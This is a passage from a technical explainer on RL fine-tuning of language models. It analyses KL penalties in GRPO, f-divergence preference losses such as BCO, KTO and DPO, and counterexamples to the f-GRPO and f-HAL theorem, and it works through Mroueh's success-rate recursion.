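With $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, the threshold equals the new expected reward, and this is no coincidence. Here $f(t) = -\ln t$, so the ratio is $\beta/(\lambda - r)$. Multiplying out and summing over responses gives $\lambda = \mu^* + \beta$, so that

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - (r(y)-\mu^*)/\beta}.$$

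Under this penalty, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the new policy's mean reward. A response whose reward falls between the old and new means therefore always loses probability, whereas under the usual KL penalty it could gain or lose.

Another way to compare penalties is to keep the KL penalty and change the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the transformed reward that makes a KL update reach the optimum of any other f-penalty. This reward is $\beta$ times the log of the desired ratio, plus a constant. For Pearson's divergence in the toy case, the transformation reduces C's reward lead over B from 0.4 to 0.10 and increases B's lead over A from 0.6 to 0.69. Pearson's penalty therefore acts like a KL penalty with a smaller reward gap between good and excellent responses.

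### The penalty inside GRPO

GRPO's original penalty samples responses from the old policy and averages $u - 1 - \ln u$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. As the last section mentioned, its gradient at a policy where training has settled matches that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Vojnovic and Yun use this to characterise GRPO's stationary policies, meaning policies that the unclipped exact update leaves unchanged when they also serve as the old policy. A response with positive probability must satisfy

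$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - (a(y) - \bar a)/\beta},$$

where $a(y)$ is the response's expected advantage in a group whose other members come from $\pi$, and $\bar a$ is the average of $a$ under $\pi$. With large groups, $a(y) - \bar a$ becomes $(r(y) - \mu_\pi)/\sigma_\pi$. This is the solution for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ with $\beta\sigma_\pi$ in place of $\beta$.

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$ and large groups, GRPO settles at about (0.165, 0.214, 0.621), with expected reward 0.75. B's probability has fallen by more than a quarter.

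Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation fully for questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability of the better answer and $q$ its probability under the reference policy. With large groups,

$$p = \frac{2\beta^2 q + 1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

With groups of two and fixed rewards, the solution is

$$p = \tfrac12\left(1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + 4\beta q}\right).$$

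At $\beta = 1$ the second formula reduces to $\sqrt{q}$, so a reference success rate of 1% becomes 10% with groups of two. It becomes 51% with large groups. With the usual KL penalty and the same $\beta$, the exact updates in the previous section raised it to 2.7% on raw rewards and to over 99% on standardised rewards.

The success rate also has a lower bound that does not depend on $q$, provided $q$ is positive. With large groups, the denominator in the stationary equation must be positive, so the better answer's standardised reward, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, must be less than $\beta$, which means $p$ exceeds $1/(1+\beta^2)$. With groups of two, the bound is $1-\beta$. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of $\beta = 0.04$ in Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library. This gives bounds of 99.8% and 96%, so the reference policy hardly affects the success rate. Real training won't reach these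 rates if the model almost never produces the correct answer, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that it samples.

After switching from the usual KL to the other one, the ratio still rises with the advantage, and the updated policy still improves on the reference policy. The weights are no longer exponential, and poor responses lose probability much more slowly. Upweighting of above-average responses fails more often than under the usual KL, except when there are only two reward levels.

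Haldar and colleagues prove their theorem on GRPO for an objective that contains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ itself. They describe the resulting exponential formula as in line with Vojnovic and Yun, but it agrees only with a variant that Vojnovic and Yun discuss as an extension, in which the trainer multiplies the penalty by the importance weight $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. The theorem's other conclusion, that stationary policies outperform the reference policy, still holds for GRPO as originally published.

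With large groups and two answers, a small $\beta$ in the variant lets the policy move all the way to the better answer, because the standard deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates, which reduces the effective penalty. A large $\beta$ produces two stationary policies. The switch between these behaviors happens at $\beta \approx 1.5$ when the reference success rate is 50%.

### Right values, wrong gradients

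GRPO's mismatch is one case of a wider problem. Summing over all possible responses is impossible, so trainers estimate KL from samples. For a sampled response, the three usual estimators are

$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\left(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

When the samples come from the current policy, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both have the right average. But an optimiser follows the gradient, and the gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

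$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\ln\pi].$$

The first part covers the change in the estimator's value on each response, and the second covers the change in which responses the policy produces. Adding the estimator to the loss supplies only the first part. Subtracting it from the reward supplies only the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, work through both placements for $k_1$ and $k_3$, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that $k_2$ has the right gradient when it is in the loss. Treating the whole response as a single choice, the algebra gives:

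| Estimator and placement | Penalty whose gradient the optimiser follows |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| $k_1$ in the loss | None; the gradient averages to zero |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss (original GRPO) | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ |

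The last of these is dangerous because its second term gives the policy an unbounded bonus as the policy's probability approaches zero on a response that the reference policy can produce. In the f-divergence formula, this penalty corresponds to $f(t) = (t+1)\ln t$, which is not convex below $t = 1$, so the proof of order preservation no longer applies.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with either $k_1$ or $k_3$ placed in either the reward or the loss. Training with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at all four values of $\beta$ they tried. Some runs with $k_1$ in the loss became unstable, probably because a gradient that averages to zero still adds noise. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage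 over $k_3$ in the loss was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain for Qwen, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on science for Llama. Some of this advantage may come from a penalty that was weaker in practice, since the comparison keeps $\beta$ fixed and smaller values of $\beta$ generally did better.

The $k_2$ estimator has some experimental support too. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimators on Sudoku, using language models that fill in text in parallel instead of one token at a time. Training with $k_2$ was stable and reached the highest reward.

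Real implementations usually apply these estimators token by token, which changes the objective again. Shah and colleagues show that $k_3$ in the loss then penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ for each next token, given text written by the current policy. This differs from the divergence between distributions over whole responses, so Vojnovic and Yun's formula only approximates what such an implementation does. Token-level $k_2$ also differs from its whole-response version, because it ignores how an early token affects the divergence later in the response.

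Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's penalty also lacks the importance weight it needs when the old policy generated the data. Their correction multiplies $k_3$ by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for each token, much like Vojnovic and Yun's variant for whole responses. Even when $\pi = \pi_{\text{old}}$ and the weight equals 1, its derivative supplies the missing second part of the gradient. With whole-response weights, the optimiser then again penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

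## Losses that estimate a divergence between good and bad responses

In the previous section, f-divergences measured how far a policy had moved from its reference. Haldar and co-authors use them to compare good responses with bad ones. Their losses train the policy to tell the two apart, and the minimum value of the loss is supposed to estimate a divergence between them. This idea led to f-GRPO, an alternative to GRPO with a theorem that guarantees higher expected reward at every step. That guarantee holds for most divergences when checked by calculation. The theorem's formula for the updated policy fails that check, and so does its guarantee for a hybrid loss that also uses human preferences.

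### Preference losses as divergence estimators

Suppose people have marked some responses to a prompt as good and others as bad. Let $p^+$ be the distribution of the good responses and $p^-$ the distribution of the bad ones. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that several popular losses for such data estimate a divergence between $p^+$ and $p^-$.

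The argument starts from a standard way to compute an f-divergence from samples. Every convex function $f$ has a conjugate,

$$f^*(u) = \sup_{t \geq 0}\,[ut - f(t)],$$

so $f(t) \geq ut - f^*(u)$ for every $u$. Set $t$ to the ratio $p^+(y)/p^-(y)$, let $u$ be any function $T(y)$, and average over the bad responses. The result is

$$D_f(p^+ \| p^-) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p^+}[T(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^-}[f^*(T(y))].$$

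The two sides are equal when $T = f'(p^+/p^-)$. This is called the variational form of the divergence. Its right-hand side contains only averages over samples, so with enough good and bad examples, we can estimate the divergence by choosing $T$ to maximize that side.

In the losses that Haldar and co-authors study, $T$ comes from the policy. They start with the implicit reward

$$r_\pi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

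which is positive when the policy has made a response more likely than the reference policy did. An increasing link function $g$ then turns $r_\pi$ into $T$ and keeps $T$ in the range where $f^*$ is finite. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[g(r_\pi)] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}[f^*(g(r_\pi))].$$

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is the easiest example to follow. It corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with $f(t) = t\ln t - (t+1)\ln\frac{t+1}{2}$ and link $g(u) = \ln 2 - \ln(1+e^{-u})$. Substituting these gives

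$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}[\ln(1+e^{-r_\pi})] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}[\ln(1+e^{r_\pi})] - \ln 4.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary logistic loss of a classifier that scores each response by $r_\pi$ to tell good from bad. The lowest achievable loss measures how different the distributions of good and bad responses are. It is $\ln 4$ if the distributions are identical, because the classifier can only guess, and zero if they never overlap, because a classifier can separate them perfectly.

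Slides by Haldar and colleagues match other losses to divergences in the same way. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also learns from individually labelled responses, corresponds to total variation distance. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares pairs of responses, corresponds to a less familiar divergence that the slides name after DPO. The 2025 paper also introduced KLDO, a new loss based on KL.

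The same work introduced alignment consistency. The website Paper Notes, which summarises machine-learning papers, gives the formal condition: the trained policy must have the form

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, h(R(y))}{Z}, \qquad R(y) = \frac{p^+(y)}{p^-(y)},$$

where $h$ never decreases and is not constant. The weight therefore has to depend on $R$ alone.

### From rewards to good and bad distributions

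A verifier supplies a score for each response but no sets of good and bad examples. In February 2026, Haldar and colleagues, with four of the five authors of the 2025 paper, proposed building the two distributions from the scores. With $[z]_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, the reward-aligned and reward-unaligned distributions are

$$D^+(y) \propto [r(y) - \mu_{\text{old}}]_+\, e^{r(y)}, \qquad D^-(y) \propto [\mu_{\text{old}} - r(y)]_+\, e^{-r(y)}.$$

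$D^+$ contains only responses with rewards above the old policy's mean, with extra weight on the best, and $D^-$ contains only responses below the mean, with extra weight on the worst. In the toy case, where the reference is the old policy and the mean reward is 0.38, $D^+$ gives B a probability of 0.192 and C a probability of 0.808, while $D^-$ gives A a probability of 1.

The old policy's probabilities affect these distributions only through the mean. Two responses with equal rewards get equal probability in $D^+$, even if the old policy generates one very often and the other almost never. This strongly affects the exact update.

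The training samples come from the old policy, not from $D^+$ or $D^-$, so they need importance weights. For a group of $G$ responses, f-GRPO estimates these as

$$w_i^{\pm} = \frac{e^{\pm r_i}/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{\pm r_j}/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j)}.$$

Responses with positive advantages use $w_i^+$, and the rest use $w_i^-$. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{old}}$ compensates for how often the old policy produces each response.

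The f-GRPO loss is then

$$L_{f\text{-GRPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1+1/\beta}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{G} a_i\,\psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \begin{cases} w_i^+\, g(r_\pi(y_i)) & a_i > 0,\\ w_i^-\, f^*(g(r_\pi(y_i))) & a_i \leq 0, \end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ is the GRPO advantage. An earlier form of the loss used only the sign of the advantage. Using its size makes the loss respond more strongly to responses far from the mean, and it also supplies the factors $[r-\mu_{\text{old}}]_+$ and $[\mu_{\text{old}}-r]_+$ in the two distributions. The factor $1+1/\beta$ offsets the $\beta$ inside $r_\pi$, which would otherwise make the gradients very small.

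For example, suppose the old policy in the toy case produces the group A, A, B, C. The group's mean reward is 0.4, and $\beta = 0.1$, as in the paper's experiments.

| Response | Advantage | Weight used | Coefficient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (each copy) | −0.94 | 0.261 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.257 | 0.33 |
| C | 1.41 | 0.574 | 2.23 |

The coefficient is $11/4$ times the weight times the size of the advantage. C counts almost seven times as much as B, partly because the old policy produces C less often.

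The weights become extreme when response probabilities are very unequal. If one correct response in a group is a thousand times less likely than another, it gets a thousand times the weight, and the probabilities of responses a few hundred tokens long can easily differ by more than that. The formula as printed would then give nearly all the weight to the least likely response in the group. If that response is below average, the good responses get almost no weight, because the sum in the denominator of $w_i^+$ includes the bad ones.

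The hybrid loss, f-HAL, combines f-GRPO with the preference loss:

$$L_{f\text{-HAL}} = \lambda L_{\text{preference}} + (1-\lambda)L_{f\text{-GRPO}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives f-GRPO, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the pure preference loss. Haldar and colleagues designed the mixture for tasks such as safety training, where preference data can limit how far the policy exploits a learned reward model.

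### What the theorem states

The paper's main result, Theorem 4.3, concerns a sequence of exact updates. The first old policy is the reference. Each later old policy is the exact minimiser from the previous step, while the reference inside $r_\pi$ stays fixed. The groups are infinitely large, so averages over samples equal true averages. Under these assumptions the theorem draws three conclusions:

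- The minimum of the f-GRPO loss is proportional to $-D_f(D^+\|D^-)$. For f-HAL, mixtures of the preference distributions and the reward-based ones replace $D^+$ and $D^-$.
- Both updates are alignment-consistent, and the theorem gives an explicit formula for each updated policy.
- Every updated policy has a higher expected reward than the reference. For f-GRPO with a canonical link, each policy also has a higher expected reward than the one before it, and the sequence reaches the highest available reward.

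A link is canonical if $g^{-1}(f'_\infty) = \infty$, where $f'_\infty$ is the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. Such a link approaches its upper limit only as the implicit reward goes to infinity. Haldar and colleagues use a canonical link for every divergence in their experiments.

For f-GRPO, the formula is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, g^{-1}\big(f'_\infty\,\mathbb{1}[D^-(y) = 0]\big)\right).$$

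The indicator equals 1 for responses outside the bad distribution, which have infinite weight under a canonical link, and 0 for the rest. Haldar and colleagues interpret this as a policy that gives below-average responses zero probability and divides all the probability among the others in proportion to their reference probabilities. In the toy case, the probability of A drops to zero, B rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and C rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If this interpretation were right, f-GRPO would upweight every above-average response, which the exact GRPO update often fails to do.

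### How the proof runs

The proof first lets the group size go to infinity. The group's mean and standard deviation then converge to the old policy's, and $G\,w_i^{\pm}$ converges to a distribution proportional to $e^{\pm r}$ divided by $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Averaging over the old policy's samples cancels $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Apart from constants, the loss becomes

$$-c^+\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[g(r_\pi)] + c^-\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}[f^*(g(r_\pi))],$$

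where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are positive numbers that depend on the prompt and the old policy.

This has the same shape as the preference loss, so the proof applies the variational form. Its optimality lemma shows that the best value of $T$ at each response is $f'(D^+/D^-)$ where $D^-$ is positive and $f'_\infty$ where only $D^+$ is positive. Setting $g(r_\pi)$ equal to that value and solving for $\pi$ gives the exponential formula. The last step rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

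Reward improvement then follows from the covariance identity. The proof of the stronger claim about every step compares each policy with the previous one. With a canonical link, each update removes all responses whose reward is below the previous policy's mean reward. This raises the mean, so the next update removes more responses, until only those with the highest reward remain.

The calculations below use the definitions and formulas in the third version of the paper but do not appear in it. They show that the proof goes wrong where it solves for $\pi$, because the lemma allows $T$ to take any value at each response, whereas a policy's probabilities must sum to one.

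### A divergence fixed in advance

Before that step, the divergence itself has a simpler problem. No response can be both above and below the mean, so $D^+$ and $D^-$ never overlap. The paper's own general definition of an f-divergence gives the value in that case:

$$D_f(D^+\|D^-) = f(0) + f'_\infty.$$

The first term comes from the bad responses, where the ratio $D^+/D^-$ is zero, and the second comes from the good ones, where $D^-$ is zero. The theorem gives only $f'_\infty$.

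| Divergence | Canonical link $g(u)$ | Theorem's value | Value by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $u$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Reverse KL | $-e^{-u}$ | 0 | $\infty$ |
| Pearson | $u$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Hellinger | $1-e^{-u}$ | 1 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\ln 2 - \ln(1+e^{-u})$ | $\ln 2$ | $2\ln 2$ |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}(1+e^{-u})^{-1}$ | $\frac{1}{2}$ | 1 |

For reverse KL, the theorem's value would mean that two distributions with no responses in common are identical. The corrected values are the same for any rewards and any policy, as long as some responses score above the mean and others below. The divergence is therefore known before training starts, so describing f-GRPO as a divergence estimator is less informative than it sounds.

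The formula for the policy has a discrepancy similar to the missing $f(0)$. For below-average responses, it evaluates $g^{-1}$ at 0, but the paper's lemma evaluates it at $f'(0)$. With the KL link, this makes no difference after rescaling, because the good responses have infinite weight either way. With reverse KL, $f'_\infty$ is also 0, so the formula gives good and bad responses the same weight. The lemma's value, $f'(0) = -\infty$, gives bad responses zero weight, as intended.

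The link for total variation only produces values between 0 and $\frac{1}{2}$, but the lemma requires a value of $-\frac{1}{2}$ for bad responses. The loss therefore cannot reach the full distance of 1, even if the policy separates good responses from bad ones perfectly.

### Probabilities that have to sum to one

These errors are easy to correct, but the one in the step that solves for $\pi$ changes the answer. In the toy case, the lemma sets the implicit reward of both B and C to infinity, which no policy can achieve. B's probability cannot exceed 1, so its ratio to the reference cannot exceed $1/0.3$, and any probability B gains is unavailable to C. The formula rescales the probabilities to sum to one only after the optimisation, and rescaling an optimum that ignores a constraint does not generally give the optimum under that constraint.

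With the KL link, the correct answer is easy to derive. Here $f^*(u) = e^{u-1}$, so apart from constants the loss is

$$-\beta\sum_{y} D^+(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c\sum_y D^-(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

for some positive $c$. The second sum is smallest when bad responses have zero probability, which also leaves more for good ones. It remains to maximise the average of $\log \pi(y)$ over $D^+$. That average equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(D^+\|\pi)$, so the maximum is at $\pi = D^+$.

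The exact update therefore gives B a probability of 0.192 and C a probability of 0.808, instead of the 0.6 and 0.4 that the formula predicts. B loses more than a third of its probability even though its reward is above average. Expected reward rises from 0.38 to 0.923, more than the predicted 0.76.

At its minimum, $\pi = D^+$, the loss equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(D^+\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far the reference policy is from the distribution of good responses. The minimum therefore doesn't estimate the divergence between good and bad responses either. In the toy case it is about $-1.04\beta$, whereas the KL divergence between $D^+$ and $D^-$ is infinite.

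Other links give different answers. With the Hellinger link, the exact update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \big(D^+(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\big)^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

which approaches $D^+$ when $\beta$ is small and approaches the formula's answer when $\beta$ is large. The Jensen–Shannon link has no closed form in general, but a numerical solution is easy to find. The table shows B's new probability, starting from 0.3.

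| Link | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.206 | 0.330 |
| Hellinger | 0.219 | 0.374 |
| Theorem's formula | 0.600 | 0.600 |

At the value of $\beta$ in the paper's experiments, B loses probability under all three.

The exact update need not preserve order either. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48, the KL link gives new probabilities of 0, 0.125 and 0.875. B's probability grows by a factor of 6.2 and C's by 1.8, even though C has the higher reward. Alignment consistency also fails, because B and C both lie entirely outside the bad distribution and so should have the same weight.

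### Why each exact step still raises reward

The claim about improvement at every step still holds, for a simpler reason than the one in the proof. Moving probability from a below-average response to an above-average one always lowers the loss. The term for good responses improves because $g$ is increasing, and the term for bad responses cannot get worse because $f^*$ never decreases. An exact minimiser therefore puts all its probability on responses with rewards above the old mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$, so its own mean reward is also above $\mu_{\text{old}}$.

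This argument requires infinite groups, an exact minimiser and a policy that can represent any distribution. It works with any strictly increasing link and doesn't use the covariance identity or the exponential formula. If the possible rewards take finitely many values, each update removes at least the lowest remaining one, so the policy reaches the highest reward after finitely many updates. In the toy case this takes two updates. The first removes A, and the second removes B because its reward of 0.6 is below the new mean of 0.923.

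Pearson's divergence is one of two in the paper that need separate treatment. The paper uses the conjugate $u^2/4 + u$ everywhere, but this is correct only for $u \geq -2$. Below $-2$, the conjugate over non-negative ratios stays at $-1$, while the paper's version rises again as $u$ decreases. The exact minimiser therefore leaves bad responses with some probability, at most $e^{-2/\beta}$ times their reference probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about two billionths.

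With reverse KL, the loss falls without limit as the probability of any single bad response approaches zero, whatever the probabilities of the other responses. The loss therefore has no well-defined exact minimiser, so the theorem does not apply to any particular policy.

The guarantee also does not depend on the size of $\beta$. Here $\beta$ only rescales the implicit reward, unlike in the KL-penalised objective, and the exact update removes every below-average response however large $\beta$ is. If the reward is flawed, the exact update can move all the policy's probability to the responses whose rewards are most inaccurate.

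With right-or-wrong rewards, the theorem's sequence of improvements reduces to one step. Unless the old success rate on a prompt is 0 or 1, every correct response has a reward above the old mean and every wrong one has a reward below it, so a single exact update reaches 100% accuracy on that prompt. None of the models trained in the paper comes close to this on the paper's tests, so actual training is very different from an exact update.

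An exact update might not be desirable. With two reward levels, $D^+$ gives every correct response the same probability, and with the KL link the exact update does too. Suppose the old policy writes a clear correct solution 60% of the time, a garbled text that happens to end with the right answer 1% of the time, and a wrong solution 39% of the time. The exact update gives the two correct responses 50% each, so accuracy rises from 61% to 100% but the clear solution becomes less likely. A plain KL penalty would instead raise the probabilities of both correct responses in the same proportion.

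This example has only one garbled response, but in reality an enormous number of strings end in a correct answer, and few of them are readable. Small groups and small steps keep practical training away from this optimum, since the model rarely samples unreadable strings. The infinite-group limit is therefore a poor guide to what f-GRPO does in practice.

### The hybrid loss

The simple argument for f-GRPO depends on good and bad responses never overlapping. Preference data does overlap, because people sometimes prefer a response that others would reject. The hybrid loss works with the mixtures

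$$M^{\pm} = \lambda p^{\pm} + (1-\lambda)\,c^{\pm} D^{\pm},$$

where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are scaling constants. The theorem's formula for f-HAL is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,g^{-1}\!\left(f'\!\left(\frac{M^+(y)}{M^-(y)}\right)\right)\right).$$

Haldar and colleagues conclude that expected reward rises by adding an assumption they call weak reward-density correspondence. It requires that, for a fixed prompt, $p^+(y)$ never decreases and $p^-(y)$ never increases as the reward of $y$ rises. The ratio $M^+/M^-$ then never falls as reward rises, and the covariance identity applies.

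The assumption is stronger than its name suggests. If $p^+$ is a non-decreasing function of reward, two responses with the same reward must be equally common among preferred responses. This rarely holds in natural language, because people use some phrasings of an equally good answer far more often than others. The pure preference loss would only need the ratio $p^+/p^-$ to rise with reward. That condition isn't enough for the mixture, because adding $D^+$ and $D^-$ can change the order of the ratios.

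The theorem's conclusion can fail even when the assumption holds. One example uses the pure preference loss ($\lambda = 1$) with the KL link, $\beta = 1$, and two responses, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1.

| | Bad response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Preferred data $p^+$ | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| Rejected data $p^-$ | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Theorem's formula | 0.069 | 0.931 |
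| Exact minimiser | 0.179 | 0.821 |

The good response is more common in the preferred data and less common in the rejected data, as the assumption requires. By the formula, expected reward should rise from 0.9 to 0.931, but the exact minimiser lowers it to 0.821. Alignment consistency also fails, because the bad response gains probability and the good one loses it.

The first term of the loss causes this, because it trains the policy to make the preferred data likely, much as ordinary supervised training does. Only 55% of the preferred responses in this data are good, whereas the reference policy already gives the good response 90% of the time. Imitating the preferred data makes the policy worse, and the term for rejected responses is too weak to compensate.

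The counterexample also applies to a true hybrid, with any fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, because the f-GRPO loss divides by the group size twice. The weights $w_i^{\pm}$ have a denominator that grows with the group, and the loss then divides the sum by $G$ again. One division is enough to turn the sum into an average, so the second makes the whole loss shrink in proportion to $1/G$. This doesn't change the minimiser of f-GRPO on its own. In f-HAL, however, the reward-based part shrinks relative to the preference part and disappears in the infinite-group limit that the theorem assumes. The limiting loss therefore has the same minimiser as the pure preference loss.

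The paper's experiments use groups of four, where the reward-based part still matters. Without the extra division, that part would also matter in larger groups, but the theorem would still fail. In the same example, with both scaling constants set to 1 and $\lambda = 0.8$, the exact minimiser lowers expected reward from 0.9 to 0.877. It raises expected reward only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.70. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Haldar and colleagues use for their hybrid runs, expected reward rises to 0.937.

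The choice of link causes part of the problem. When good and bad data have the same distribution, they give no reason to change the policy, so the implicit reward of every response should be 0. With the link $g(u) = u$, however, it is 1 by the lemma. Using $g(u) = u + 1$ instead corrects this, and expected reward in the two-response example then rises to 0.920.

The corrected link still fails in other cases. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 0.1 and 1 and reference probabilities 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the preferred data, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the rejected data. The reward-density assumption holds, but at $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ the exact minimiser moves probability from the best response to the one with reward 0.1, and expected reward falls from 0.819 to 0.734. The formula would give these two responses equal weights, because they have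 the same ratio of preferred to rejected probability. The exact minimiser favours the one with reward 0.1 because the probabilities must sum to 1, and increasing the smaller reference probability by a given factor takes less probability from the other responses.

The older KLDO loss avoids this problem for a single prompt. Paper Notes gives it as

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_\pi] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{p^-}[e^{r_\pi}].$$

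Adding a constant to every implicit reward changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so the loss stays the same. We can therefore find the best implicit rewards without requiring the probabilities to sum to one, then add the constant that makes them do so. The exact minimiser is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,R(y)^{1/\beta}$ and is alignment-consistent. In the two-response example, it gives the good response a probability of 0.931, which matches the value from the f-HAL formula.

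With many prompts, the argument works only if the loss takes a separate logarithm for each prompt. The standard form of this estimator takes the logarithm of an average over all prompts. Adding the same constant to every implicit reward still leaves that loss unchanged, but making each prompt's probabilities sum to one generally requires a different constant for each prompt.

Comparing responses to the same prompt also avoids the constraint. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so any constant specific to the prompt cancels. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* generalises DPO to a family of losses that match probability ratios. These ratios uniquely determine the target policy, so the method doesn't need to compute a normalising constant.

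## Improvement over the starting model and improvement at every step

Exact f-GRPO updates raise expected reward at every step. Exact GRPO updates with the usual KL penalty improve on the reference policy, but they can produce a policy much worse than the previous one. This is easiest to see with binary rewards, because the success rate on each prompt then describes the whole course of training.

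### A recursion for the success rate

Let $p_n$ be the success rate on one prompt after $n$ exact updates, with $p_0 = p_{\text{ref}}$. GRPO standardises rewards with the old policy's mean and a slightly enlarged standard deviation,

$$s_n = \sqrt{p_n(1-p_n) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small smoothing constant. A correct response has advantage $(1-p_{n-1})/s_{n-1}$ and a wrong one has $-p_{n-1}/s_{n-1}$, so the two differ by exactly $1/s_{n-1}$. The exact update under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales. Dividing the total for correct responses by the total for wrong ones removes the normalising constant and leaves

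$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\, s_{n-1}}\right).$$

This is Mroueh's recursion, written in terms of odds. The old policy enters only through $s_{n-1}$. Each update multiplies the reference policy's odds, rather than the old policy's, by a factor that depends on how spread out the old policy's rewards were.

With $\beta = 1$, negligible smoothing and a reference success rate of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9), the first four updates are as follows.

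| Update | Old success rate | $s$ | Factor on the reference odds | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 28.0 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.429 | 10.3 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 0.534 | 0.499 | 7.42 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 0.452 | 0.498 | 7.46 | 0.453 |

The second update lowers the success rate by 22 percentage points, even though the optimiser is working correctly. Rewards vary more at a success rate of 76% than at 10%, so dividing them by their standard deviation weakens the penalty less. With the same $\beta$, the penalty then pulls the policy back towards the reference.

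The success rate stays above 0.10 throughout. Mroueh proves that any fixed point has a higher success rate than the reference policy, unless the reference rate is 0 or 1, and the proof needs only the fact that the exponential is always greater than 1. The same argument shows that every policy in the sequence improves on the reference, whether or not the sequence converges, although the theorem doesn't state this. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most one half, so without smoothing the exponential is at least $e^{2/\beta}$. For $\beta = 1$ and a starting success rate of 10%, this puts every later success rate above 0.45.

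### Where the recursion settles

Without the smoothing constant $\varepsilon$, the factor is undefined when the old policy always fails or always succeeds. This matters because the recursion must be continuous from 0 to 1 for the usual argument that a fixed point exists to apply. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value in most of Mroueh's plots, the exponent is at most about $316/\beta$. This bound is still so large that a success rate indistinguishable from 1 is almost always a fixed point.

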